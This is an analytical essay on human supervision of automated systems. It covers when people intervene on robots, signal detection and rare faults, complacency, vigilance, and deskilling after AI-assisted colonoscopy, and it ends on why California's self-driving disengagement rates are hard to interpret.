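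To judge the robot's actions, the researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates. They compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best action at the same moment, and the ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. The change in estimated value over time distinguished the two cases much better. For every participant and every task, the estimated value had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover.

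They therefore proposed a rule with a short memory:

g = α if V(x_t) − V(x_{t−k}) < δ

g = β otherwise

The rule compares the current value with the value k steps earlier. If the value has risen by less than δ, the person intervenes with probability α, and otherwise with a lower probability β. The researchers took α and β from the intervention rates in the human data. They chose k and δ by trying every k from 1 to 32 and a range of δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and used the same k and δ for all participants and tasks.

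They then compared three rules on held-out data. Precision is the share of a rule's predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures, using the random rule's rate of 8.4% as the share of moments with an intervention.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Other moments wrongly flagged | d′ |
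|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0 |
| Quality of the action | 11.4% | 44.9% | 32% | 0.3 |
| Progress | 17.5% | 60.6% | 26% | 0.9 |

The progress rule is clearly the best of the three, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicts don't happen. It may describe well when people are more likely to step in, but a designer couldn't use it to tell when a particular person is about to.

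The result also depends on what counts as an action. A robot arm moves only a short distance at each time step, so one bad movement does little harm, and the next can usually undo it. If the value of a situation shrinks by 1% for each extra step needed to finish, an action that wastes two steps has a value ratio of 0.98. Bad and good actions will then have nearly the same ratio, even if people care a great deal about bad actions.

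Reaction time adds to the problem. Van Ham and colleagues allowed 0.3 to 0.6 seconds between noticing a change and pressing a button. If people take control half a second after a bad movement, the robot may be doing something harmless by then. A fairer test would compare the progress rule with one that uses the worst action in the previous second.

The participants may also have been thinking about progress because of their instructions. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making "insufficient progress". If that was the instruction, the finding partly reflects how well people follow instructions. The study also had only eight participants, all of whom had experience with robots. The 200,000 transitions don't make up for the small sample, because thousands of them come from the same person watching the same task.

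The researchers tuned k and δ on human data they describe as held out. They describe the comparison data the same way, but don't make clear whether the two sets were separate. If the sets overlapped, the progress rule had an advantage. That advantage is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the rule has only two parameters and their values are the same for everyone.

They also checked whether simulated people who follow the rule lead to the same conclusions as real people. Four participants supervised six learning algorithms on two tasks, in 48 runs total. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then did the same with simulated people. With the progress rule, the two rankings matched exactly. Two random rankings of six items would match only once in 720 tries on average, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the human ranking rests on eight runs per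 algorithm, and another four people might have produced a different one. The match is also weak evidence about timing, because a rule could intervene at the wrong moments and still rank the best algorithm first.

When participants took over, their action was better than the robot's only 51.8% to 69.9% of the time, according to the reference values, and in 30.1% of takeovers the robot ended up further from its goal. These results are hard to reconcile with a monitor who accurately compares the two actions and steps in only when their own is better. They are compatible with a monitor who overrates their own control, or who sees that the robot is stuck and tries something else. Another possibility is that the reference policy undervalues a good strategy that differs from its own.

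### Two rules on one trajectory

Suppose a robot arm needs 20 steps to pick up a can and put it in a box. Let the value of a situation be minus the number of steps the robot would still need if it acted perfectly from then on. A perfect action raises the value by 1. An action that leaves the value unchanged wastes one step, and one that lowers it by 1 wastes two.

One simulated monitor steps in when a single action wastes at least two steps. The other steps in when the value has risen by less than 1 over the last four steps (k = 4, δ = 1). To keep the timing clear, both always step in when their condition holds, and the table shows what the robot would do if nobody intervened.

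| Step | What the robot does | Value | Steps wasted | Rise over four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Moves towards the can | −16 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Nudges the can away | −17 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Follows the can | −16 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | Follows the can | −15 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | Reaches the can | −14 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | Hovers | −14 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | Hovers | −14 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | Hovers | −14 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | Hovers | −14 | 1 | 0 |

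The action-quality rule fires at step 5, when the robot nudges the can. The progress rule doesn't fire then, because the three good steps before the nudge outweigh it. The robot recovers without help, but from step 9 it hovers above the can. No single moment of hovering is bad enough to trigger the action-quality rule, but the progress rule fires at step 12.

The two rules use the same information here. The rise over four steps is always four minus the steps wasted in that time, so a lack of progress is just slightly bad actions adding up. Lowering the action-quality rule's threshold to one wasted step would make it catch the hovering, but it would then fire at every pause. The rules differ in how much of the past they assume people take into account.

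The delay is harmless when the worst outcome is a robot hovering over a can, but more serious when a car is heading towards an obstacle. If value is calculated assuming perfect driving from now on, it stays high while a perfect driver could still swerve and drops only when a crash is unavoidable. A monitor who waited for that drop would step in too late. They would have to predict what the car will do, as in Korkmaz and Bıyık's rule, and weigh that prediction against the chance that the car will correct itself. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested only tabletop tasks, so people may have been patient there because they had little to lose by waiting.

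### Too early or too late

The choice between acting on a prediction and waiting for proof also arises in air traffic control. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes while controllers stepped in only in exceptional situations. They gathered four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a static radar picture and gave them rules for the future system. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were crossing, and one aircraft had just reported that it was starting to climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed.

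The group first tried to predict where the aircraft would go, but disagreed. One controller then suggested taking control of all the incoming traffic and keeping the aircraft five miles apart. Others objected that this would cause a scramble and might use twice the space needed. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would flood the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft could make matters worse, since nobody would know what those behind would do. A general warning would be of little use unless the controllers knew the silent aircraft's plans. Eventually one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

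Dekker and Woods conclude that intervening early is hard to justify, but waiting makes an intervention hard to carry out. Early on, the air traffic controller doesn't know which aircraft will be affected, so they have to restrict many of them, and most of those restrictions will turn out to be unnecessary. If they wait until the danger is clear, they have time to instruct only a few aircraft and must take detailed control of them while the situation gets worse.

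This example uses invented figures to show when waiting is better than taking over. Here p is the probability that the situation will end badly without help, and w is the probability that a takeover would then prevent the bad outcome. Preventing it has a value of 100, and an unnecessary takeover has a value of −20. The expected value of taking over is therefore 100pw − 20(1 − p).

| | p | w | Worth of taking over | w if options vanish faster | Worth of taking over |
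|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.9 | −9 | 0.9 | −9 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.15 | −2.5 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 0 | −1 |

In the first case the monitor should wait for more evidence, but not for certainty. In the second there is no good moment to step in, because the chance of a successful rescue disappears before the evidence arrives. Dekker and Woods believe that controllers would be in something like this second position, and that neither training nor experience would remove the dilemma. Their study is better evidence that the conflict exists than it is for that prediction. It had six people discuss a still picture without a time limit, which can show which considerations conflict, but not how often real controllers would have no workable option.

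They also distinguish an anomaly, which is unusual behaviour in the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is in charge isn't handling it well. An aircraft without a radio is an anomaly. It becomes an exception if nearby pilots are unlikely to keep clear of it. An error threshold responds to anomalies, while the progress rule comes closer to detecting exceptions, since a robot that makes a mistake and recovers doesn't set it off. Dekker and Woods argue that a threshold alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because its designer still has to choose between warning too early and warning too late.

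Monitors may also hesitate because they don't know how their actions will interact with the machine's. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often couldn't tell whether the automation was already compensating for a problem. Unsure whether stepping in would interfere with the automation, they frequently let the problem grow.

Experience may not teach people when to step in. After a late intervention that barely works, controllers tend to step in earlier next time. But when they step in early, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so they can't tell whether they needed to. They may then gradually start waiting longer again, until the next close call. The same problem makes it hard to label interventions as hits or false alarms. If an expert in a test car takes the wheel two seconds before a possible crash, the log can't show whether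 the driving policy would have turned in time.

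## Why do people miss more faults when faults are rare?

Operators tend to catch a smaller share of faults when a process rarely fails. At least four things can cause this. An operator may require more evidence before acting, attend to other work, tire during a long watch, or lack practice at recognising faults because there are few close calls to learn from. The cause matters because an operator who saw a fault and dismissed it needs different help from one who was looking at another screen.

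### Requiring more evidence

Even a monitor who never looks away or tires should catch a smaller proportion of faults as faults become rarer, because a larger share of the actions that look wrong are sound. Signal detection theory predicts the size of this effect.

Take a monitor with a sensitivity, d′, of 2, who considers one missed fault as bad as 100 false alarms. Let p be the share of actions that are faults. The monitor should step in whenever

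100 × P(fault | impression) > P(sound | impression)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action is a fault are the odds before the monitor sees it, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often faults give that impression than sound actions do. With two bell curves of equal width, it is e^(d′x) for an impression x standard deviations above the midpoint between them. The best criterion, c, is the point where the two sides balance:

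100 × e^(d′c) × p/(1 − p) = 1, so c = ln((1 − p)/(100p)) / d′

The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in Korkmaz and Bıyık's rule.

If one action in 10 is a fault, (1 − p)/(100p) is 0.09. Its logarithm is −2.41, so c is −1.20 and the hit rate is Φ(2.20), or 99%. If one action in 1,000 is a fault, the ratio is 9.99. Its logarithm is 2.30, so c is 1.15 and the hit rate drops to Φ(−0.15), or 44%.

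| Share of actions that are faults | Best criterion, c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults missed per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −1.20 | 99% | 58% | 138 |
| 1 in 100 | −0.01 | 84% | 16% | 157 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |

The monitor in the first row catches nearly every fault, but only by stopping more than half of all sound actions. If they kept the same criterion when faults fell to 1 in 1,000, they would catch about 55 more faults in every 100,000 actions than with the best criterion, but would stop about 56,000 more sound actions. Even if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the extra false alarms would do more harm than the extra catches would prevent.

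The last column shows that cutting the fault rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 doesn't reduce the number of missed faults, because the stricter criterion makes people miss a larger share of the faults that remain. The number falls only if the fault rate drops further.

These figures depend heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With one fault in 1,000 actions, a monitor who considers a miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms should still catch 98% of faults, even though that means stopping over half of the sound actions.

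People searching pictures also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools among other objects missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in 100 did. Later experiments with simulated luggage X-rays found that false alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests that people became less willing to report a target rather than less able to see one. People also gave up sooner on each picture, so they never looked at some of the targets they missed. Some misses may happen because people give the wrong answer by accident. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, although later work with harder pictures found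 that many misses remained.

### A machine that gets worse without notice

A monitor may also need to notice that the whole process is getting worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people checked smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of twelve scenarios, participants first learned, usually over 60 trials, how reliable the aid was, which was either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had got worse.

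The table shows the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end, calculated from the model Tan and colleagues fitted to the data.

| Drop in reliability | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

If a five-point drop in reliability counts as a fault and no drop as the sound case, sensitivity is about 1.0 and the criterion about 0 for the less reliable aid, compared with about 1.5 and 0.6 for the more reliable one. People therefore found it easier to tell when the better aid had changed, presumably because a rise in errors from 10% to 15% is more noticeable than one from 25% to 30%. They still missed more of the better aid's drops because they required more evidence before reporting one. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because participants had to check every output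 from both aids.

Tan and colleagues summarise the results as the drop in reliability at which the chance of a report reaches 50%. For the 90% aid, this threshold fell from 15.7 points after 20 trials to 4.6 after 100. For the 75% aid, it fell from 18.2 to 2.5. The early figures are extrapolations, since the largest drop in the experiment was 10 points. The later figures overstate how well people detected change, because the analysis counts whether someone has reported a failure by a given trial. The chance of a report can therefore only rise with time, even when nothing has changed. With the 75% aid, false reports alone brought it to 31%.

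Neither aid's errors were rare, and the task gets much harder when errors are rare. If a process makes errors at rate p, a monitor can expect about np errors in n actions, with a standard deviation of about √(np). If the rate doubles, they see about np more, which is a difference of √(np) standard deviations, so a sensitivity of 2 requires np to be 4. A monitor who spots every error can therefore detect a doubling after about 40 actions if the original rate was 1 in 10, but needs about 4,000 if it was 1 in 1,000. If they catch only 44% of the errors, as in the earlier calculation, they need about 9,000.

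### Attention given to other tasks

People who monitor automation while doing other work may miss a fault entirely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments on a flight simulation in which an automatic system handled most of the gauge faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were much worse at detecting the system's failures than people with alternating reliability.

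*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design with 24 people in more detail. The two levels of reliability were 87.5% and 56.25%, which Bagheri and Jamieson later used too. When the system missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on above the gauges. From the fifth ten-minute block onwards, people with variable reliability caught more than 80% of the system's failures, while the rate in the constant group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic correction, leaving all 16 malfunctions in each block to the participant. The constant group then improved but didn't catch up with the variable group. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did the whole task by hand.

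Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, and that variations in reliability made no difference. The failures were therefore visible enough, but people missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also found across many studies that complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once, affected experts as well as beginners, and persisted despite simple practice. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, cites a similar simulation in which people caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring task by hand, but fewer than 40% when it was automated. Pilots caught fewer than 60% with automation.

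These experiments are weaker evidence about rarity than their fame suggests, because they mainly compared constant with variable reliability rather than rare with common failures. The 1992 experiment did include a comparison of rare and common failures, because people with constant reliability had either two or seven failures to catch in each block. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups, which they called somewhat surprising. But with 24 people divided among four conditions, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Gawron reports another experiment from the same research group in which detection did fall as reliability rose.

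### A network that learns to leave faults to the machine

Farrell and Lewandowsky tried to explain complacency as a result of learning. Their paper, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), simulates an operator as a network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effects of task complexity and of variable reliability, and the recovery that follows when the operator periodically regains manual control.

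A much simpler model with a single connection shows how this kind of learning can make a person stop responding. It is an illustration, not Farrell and Lewandowsky's network. Let w be the strength of the connection between "a gauge is out of range" and "press the key", which is also the probability that the person responds. After each malfunction, w changes as follows:

w(new) = w(old) + 0.1 × (t − w(old))

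Here t is 1 if the person had to correct the malfunction, and 0 if the machine did it for them. The steps are:

1. The person practises by hand. Every malfunction needs a response, so w climbs close to 1.
2. The machine takes over and corrects 87.5% of malfunctions. Most gauge readings that go out of range now call for no response, so t is usually 0.
3. After one block of 16 malfunctions, w has fallen to about 0.29 on average. It eventually settles near 0.125, the share of malfunctions that the machine leaves to the person.
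4. The machine fails. The gauge looks the same as it did in practice, but the person now has only about a one in eight chance of responding.
5. If the person then does one block by hand, w climbs back to about 0.84. After another automated block it is down to about 0.26.

The person in this model has learned from many examples that an abnormal gauge reading usually requires no action, without ever deciding to trust the machine.

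The single connection reproduces complacency and the recovery after manual control, but predicts the opposite of the most important experimental result. If the machine's reliability alternates between 87.5% and 56.25%, w moves between about 0.17 and 0.39. People with variable reliability should then do worse than people with constant low reliability, whose w settles near 0.44. In the experiment, they did much better. To fit this result, a model has to respond to changes in reliability as well as to the average, for example by increasing attention when the machine's recent behaviour is unpredictable. Farrell and Lewandowsky's network reproduces the benefit of variable reliability. They built it when that result was already well known, so its fit shows that learning could explain the result but doesn't rule out other explanations.

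### A long watch

People also get worse at detecting faults as a watch goes on, even when the machine's behavior doesn't change. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They rated the task as demanding and stressful, although the car did all the driving.

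A follow-up with 60 drivers tested whether they were bored or overloaded. In a simulation, the car drove through fog past other cars waiting at junctions, and the driver pressed a button if one stuck out into their lane. Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over the 40 minutes, according to New Atlas. Drivers did worse when a car appeared every two seconds instead of every four, and when they couldn't predict which side of the road it would be on. If boredom had been the problem, more activity should have helped, so the researchers favour overload. That explanation is reasonable for the simulation, but a driver on an empty motorway has far less to inspect, and boredom may matter more there.

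Tiredness may not explain the whole decline, either. In the follow-up, detection fell mostly between the first and second ten minutes, and false alarms fell too. About 5% of the waiting cars were dangerous in the main drive, down from 10% in the practice drive. Drivers may have been adjusting to the lower rate by requiring more evidence, as people do in visual search. This would reduce both hits and false alarms without reducing sensitivity.

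Hazards were also fairly frequent, with 8 or 16 every ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real monitoring in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), which used one automation failure in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Fatigue could again explain this, but someone who has watched a machine work perfectly for 20 minutes also has better reason to trust it than someone who has watched for five. To separate fatigue from trust, an experimenter would have to let people rest without letting them forget how reliable the machine had been.

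### Losing practice and losing track

A person monitoring a system may be alert, looking at the right display and ready to act, but still not recognise a fault. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) compared people who controlled a cursor to follow a target around a screen with people who watched an autopilot do it. From time to time the cursor's response to the controls changed, and participants pulled a trigger when they noticed. Those who controlled the cursor themselves detected the changes faster and more accurately.

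An earlier conference paper by Kessel and Wickens, *The Internal Model*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighteen students worked in three groups over six days. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored the autopilot for three. Another did the reverse, and the third monitored throughout. After the first two groups switched tasks, the group that had started by controlling the cursor monitored better than the group that had only monitored. Practice at monitoring gave at most a small, brief advantage to people who then took control.

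This suggests that operating a system teaches people something about how it behaves that is hard to learn by watching. It doesn't show how quickly that knowledge fades, because participants who switched to monitoring had been in control only days earlier. The changes also weren't rare, with about five in each two-and-a-half-minute trial.

In a separate experiment, which Gawron describes, Kessel and Wickens removed the joystick's resistance, and controllers were no worse at detecting changes. This suggests that their advantage didn't come from feeling the change through the joystick. Touch also can't explain why former controllers made better monitors, since they had no joystick to feel while monitoring.

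Other experiments found the opposite. Gawron describes one by Ephrath and Curry (1977), in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility. The pilots took longer to notice a failure on an axis they were controlling by hand than on one under automatic control, and they missed failures altogether only on the hand-controlled axes. To reconcile the results, William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling by hand helps people notice failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to notice those cues. Following a cursor on a screen probably meets both conditions, while landing an aircraft blind may leave no attention to spare. Someone monitoring automation who has to take over in an emergency is likely to be in the same position as the pilots.

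Operators can also lose track of what the process is doing, even if they know how it works in general. In an experiment that Gawron reports, 30 maritime students diagnosed disturbances on a simulated ship. One system asked them to enter readings before it gave advice, and the other diagnosed the problem by itself. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic system took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered readings took a more structured approach to the problem. Slides from the National Academies describe a similar pattern in a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. While the automation was working well, people understood the current situation less well when it did more of the work.

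### Endoscopists after three months with AI

Recent evidence from hospitals suggests that experienced professionals may also get worse after working with automation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the system was introduced, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers took colonoscopies done without AI and compared those from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after.

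Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for other factors, including the patients' age and sex, they estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

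Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so the detection rate isn't a hit rate. A drop could mean that doctors missed more adenomas or that there were fewer to find. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) writes that the adjustment probably left some of these differences uncorrected. She also notes that there were too few procedures to analyse each doctor separately, and that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they search most carefully.

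The doctors may have been busier after the AI arrived. The published counts are 795 eligible colonoscopies before its arrival and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The researchers excluded the first 100 at each centre from the second count to give doctors time to get used to the system. The same 19 doctors therefore seem to have done at least 74% more procedures in a period of similar length. If they rushed or were tired, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill.

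If the AI did cause the drop, it more plausibly changed how the doctors search than made them forget what an adenoma looks like. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget. Zhou points to an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI marked the polyps. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker might keep searching that way when the AI is off. The doctors in the study found about as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths, per procedure as before (0.063 against 0.062), though these are rare enough that a real change might not have shown up. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

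### Can so little checking be rational?

One objection is that many of these misses aren't failures, since even the best monitor looks less often and requires more evidence when faults are rare. This explains the criterion results well, since the 44% hit rate in the first table is the best a monitor can do with those penalties for errors. It also fits the finding that people caught nearly everything when the gauges were their only task, because looking at them no longer took time from anything else. Participants in the 1992 experiment were told to focus on steering and fuel while also supervising the automatic system, so some of their misses may have come from following instructions.

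Rational checking explains the gap between constant and variable reliability less well. The variable system corrected about 72% of malfunctions on average, which is between the two constant levels. If every missed failure does the same harm, people with the variable system should have looked at a rate between those of the two constant groups. If only the share of failures matters, all the groups should have looked about equally often. Neither assumption predicts that people with variable reliability would do much better than everyone else.

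An unpredictable machine may give people more reason to look, because each look also tells them how well it is working at the moment. That alone doesn't explain why people with constant reliability failed to catch up in the 20 minutes after the automatic correction stopped, when they had 16 malfunctions to deal with every ten minutes. They may have looked so seldom that they were slow to notice the change. If so, their checking may have been reasonable for the machine they had been watching, but it also kept them from finding out that the machine had changed.

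The simulated drives also count against the objection because drivers had no other task that needed their attention. Even if monitoring takes more effort as people tire, and they sensibly attend less as a result, the long watch is still what wears them down.

The objection doesn't explain Kessel and Wickens' results. Their participants earned more if they detected changes well, yet those who had only monitored still did worse. They had as much reason to look as anyone, but knew less about how the system behaved. Nor does the objection explain the endoscopy results, if the AI was the cause. Finding adenomas was at least as important on days when the AI was off as it had been before the AI arrived. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss on those days, since trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points when it is on. That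 could justify using the AI, but not a doctor searching less carefully without it.

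## What does a falling intervention rate show?

The intervention rate falls when a process makes fewer faults or when the monitor catches a smaller share of them. The rate alone doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

### One number, three unknowns

Suppose a process takes 1,000 actions, of which F are faults. If the monitor's hit rate is h and their false-alarm rate is f, the number of interventions is:

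I = hF + f(1,000 − F)

The log gives I but not F, h or f, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. Even if the monitor never steps in unnecessarily, two unknowns remain. The table starts with a process that makes 20 faults per 1,000 actions and shows two ways interventions could fall from 18 to 4.5 per 1,000 actions.

| | Faults | Share caught | Interventions | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
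| Before | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| After, if the monitor is as good as before | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| After, if the monitor catches far less | 15 | 30% | 4.5 | 10.5 |

In the last row the process really has improved, making 15 faults instead of 20, but more than five times as many faults get through.

If there are no false alarms, a monitor who intervenes I times and catches a fraction h of faults misses I(1 − h)/h faults. With 4.5 interventions, the process is making fewer faults than before if the monitor catches more than 22.5% of them, but fewer faults get through than before only if the monitor catches more than 69%. Between those two figures, the process makes fewer faults than before, but a larger number get past the monitor.

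The rate can also fall because the monitor raises fewer false alarms. If the first monitor also stepped in on 1% of sound actions, the log would contain about 28 interventions instead of 18. A monitor who learned to leave those actions alone would cut the rate by about a third without changing the process or the number of faults caught.

The intervention rate can mislead even when it seems to follow the fault rate closely. The ideal monitor from the earlier calculation has a d′ of 2 and always uses the best criterion. This monitor steps in on about 168 of every 1,000 actions when one action in 100 is a fault, and on about 16 when one in 1,000 is. Interventions and faults both fall about tenfold, but missed faults fall only about threefold, and at least 95% of the interventions are false alarms at either fault rate.

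### What California counted

The best-known public record of interventions comes from self-driving cars in California. From 2014 the state required companies testing them on public roads to report every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as an event in which either the car's technology detected a failure and switched off the autonomous mode, or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies also reported the miles driven each month, the circumstances of each disengagement, and who or what had started it.

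According to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*, the first reports showed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles for Google and 967 in 1,337 miles for Mercedes-Benz. Google's project later became Waymo, whose figures the table tracks. They come from the same article, Waymo (2018), Waymo (2019), the paper *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, and the consultancy IDTechEx. Each reporting year ends in November.

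| Year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 5,000 |
| 2017 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 13,182 |
| 2020 | about 29,900 |
| 2021 | about 8,000 |

In 2020, the best year, Waymo drove just under 629,000 miles in California, according to The Robot Report, which implies only about 21 disengagements. With so few, the underlying average could be anywhere between about 20,000 and 48,000 miles per disengagement, given chance variation alone.

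The drop in 2021 is too large to be chance. IDTechEx links it to Waymo's decision to do much more of its testing in San Francisco, which has dense traffic and many cyclists. That explanation seems more likely than the cars becoming almost four times worse in a year. But if harder streets can cut the figure by almost three-quarters, easier streets or a different mix of tests could have produced some of the earlier gains.

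Companies also changed their cars and procedures at the same time. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, reported the two halves of 2019 separately because disengagements per mile had dropped sharply between them. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, the company attributed the drop to upgrades and revamped testing procedures. Better software would reduce F, while new instructions to the drivers could change h and f. The published figures don't separate these effects.

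The reports distinguish takeovers started by the driver from those started by the car, but both counts can be read in more than one way. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a finding that automatic disengagements became fewer while the rate of manual ones stayed high, and takes this as a sign that people still don't trust the technology. Drivers may instead have been catching faults that the cars couldn't detect. The fall in automatic disengagements is ambiguous too, because a car that became worse at detecting its own failures would also disengage less often.

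Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, also explain manual takeovers by trust. In the first year's reports, months with more automatic disengagements per mile had more manual ones (a correlation of 0.73), and they suggest that drivers who had seen the car disengage were quicker to take over. But only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported both kinds, and their overall rates differed by a factor of several hundred. That difference could produce much of the correlation if the analysis pooled the two companies' months. Difficult streets would also make both kinds of disengagement more common, regardless of how much drivers trusted the car.

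### Why companies' rates could not be compared

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published the reports, warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). People used them to rank companies anyway, because the figures were standardised and public.

Test drivers take over for different reasons. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, wrote that its drivers sometimes did so as a courtesy to other road users or out of caution, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. A company that encourages caution will have more unnecessary takeovers and a worse published rate, even though its testing may be safer.

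Companies then have to decide which takeovers to report. Google reported a manual takeover only if safety had required it, and used a simulator to work out what would have happened without it. According to Dixit and colleagues, 13 of the 69 takeovers Google reported were cases where the car would have been in a collision if the driver hadn't taken over. Google classed the other 56 as safety-critical for other reasons, such as the car failing to yield properly to a pedestrian. This is a sensible way to separate hits from false alarms, but it can't reveal misses, because the simulations start from moments when a driver acted.

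Other companies gave much less detail. In *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, the law firm Fenwick complains about entries such as "planned disengagements". The phrase could mean a deliberate test with an artificial malfunction, or software so immature that the company expected it to fail.

The measure also gave drivers a reason not to intervene. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, gives a made-up example in Safe Autonomy (2020). A car is about to run a red light. The driver, whose employer wants few disengagements, sees no cross traffic and lets it happen. The driver detected the fault but chose not to intervene, so the log looks the same as if the car had stopped at the light.

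Companies also chose their own roads and tests. Vogt argued that the metric pushed them to test in easier places. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a company trying out a new component should expect a different rate from one testing a finished car. Apple's figure rose from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a year, but the company also drove far fewer miles, according to Claims Journal (2020). Nuro's fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog presents this as evidence that the technology is unproven. It may be, but harder routes or more cautious drivers would also lower the figure.

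Disengagement rates can't be compared directly with crash rates either, because not every takeover prevents a crash. In Google's simulations, fewer than one in five did. The best rate in California in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* sets this beside an estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for all cars in the United States. The first figure is about sixteen times the second, but this doesn't show that the self-driving cars were sixteen times more dangerous.

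The set of cars in the reports kept changing too. Companies didn't have to report disengagements for services running under a deployment permit, so a car could leave the statistics when it became good enough to carry the public. According to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), the total distance tested fell from over 9 million miles to about 4.5 million in the year to November 2024. It rose above 9 million again the year after. A statewide rate would therefore have covered a different mix of companies and tests each year.

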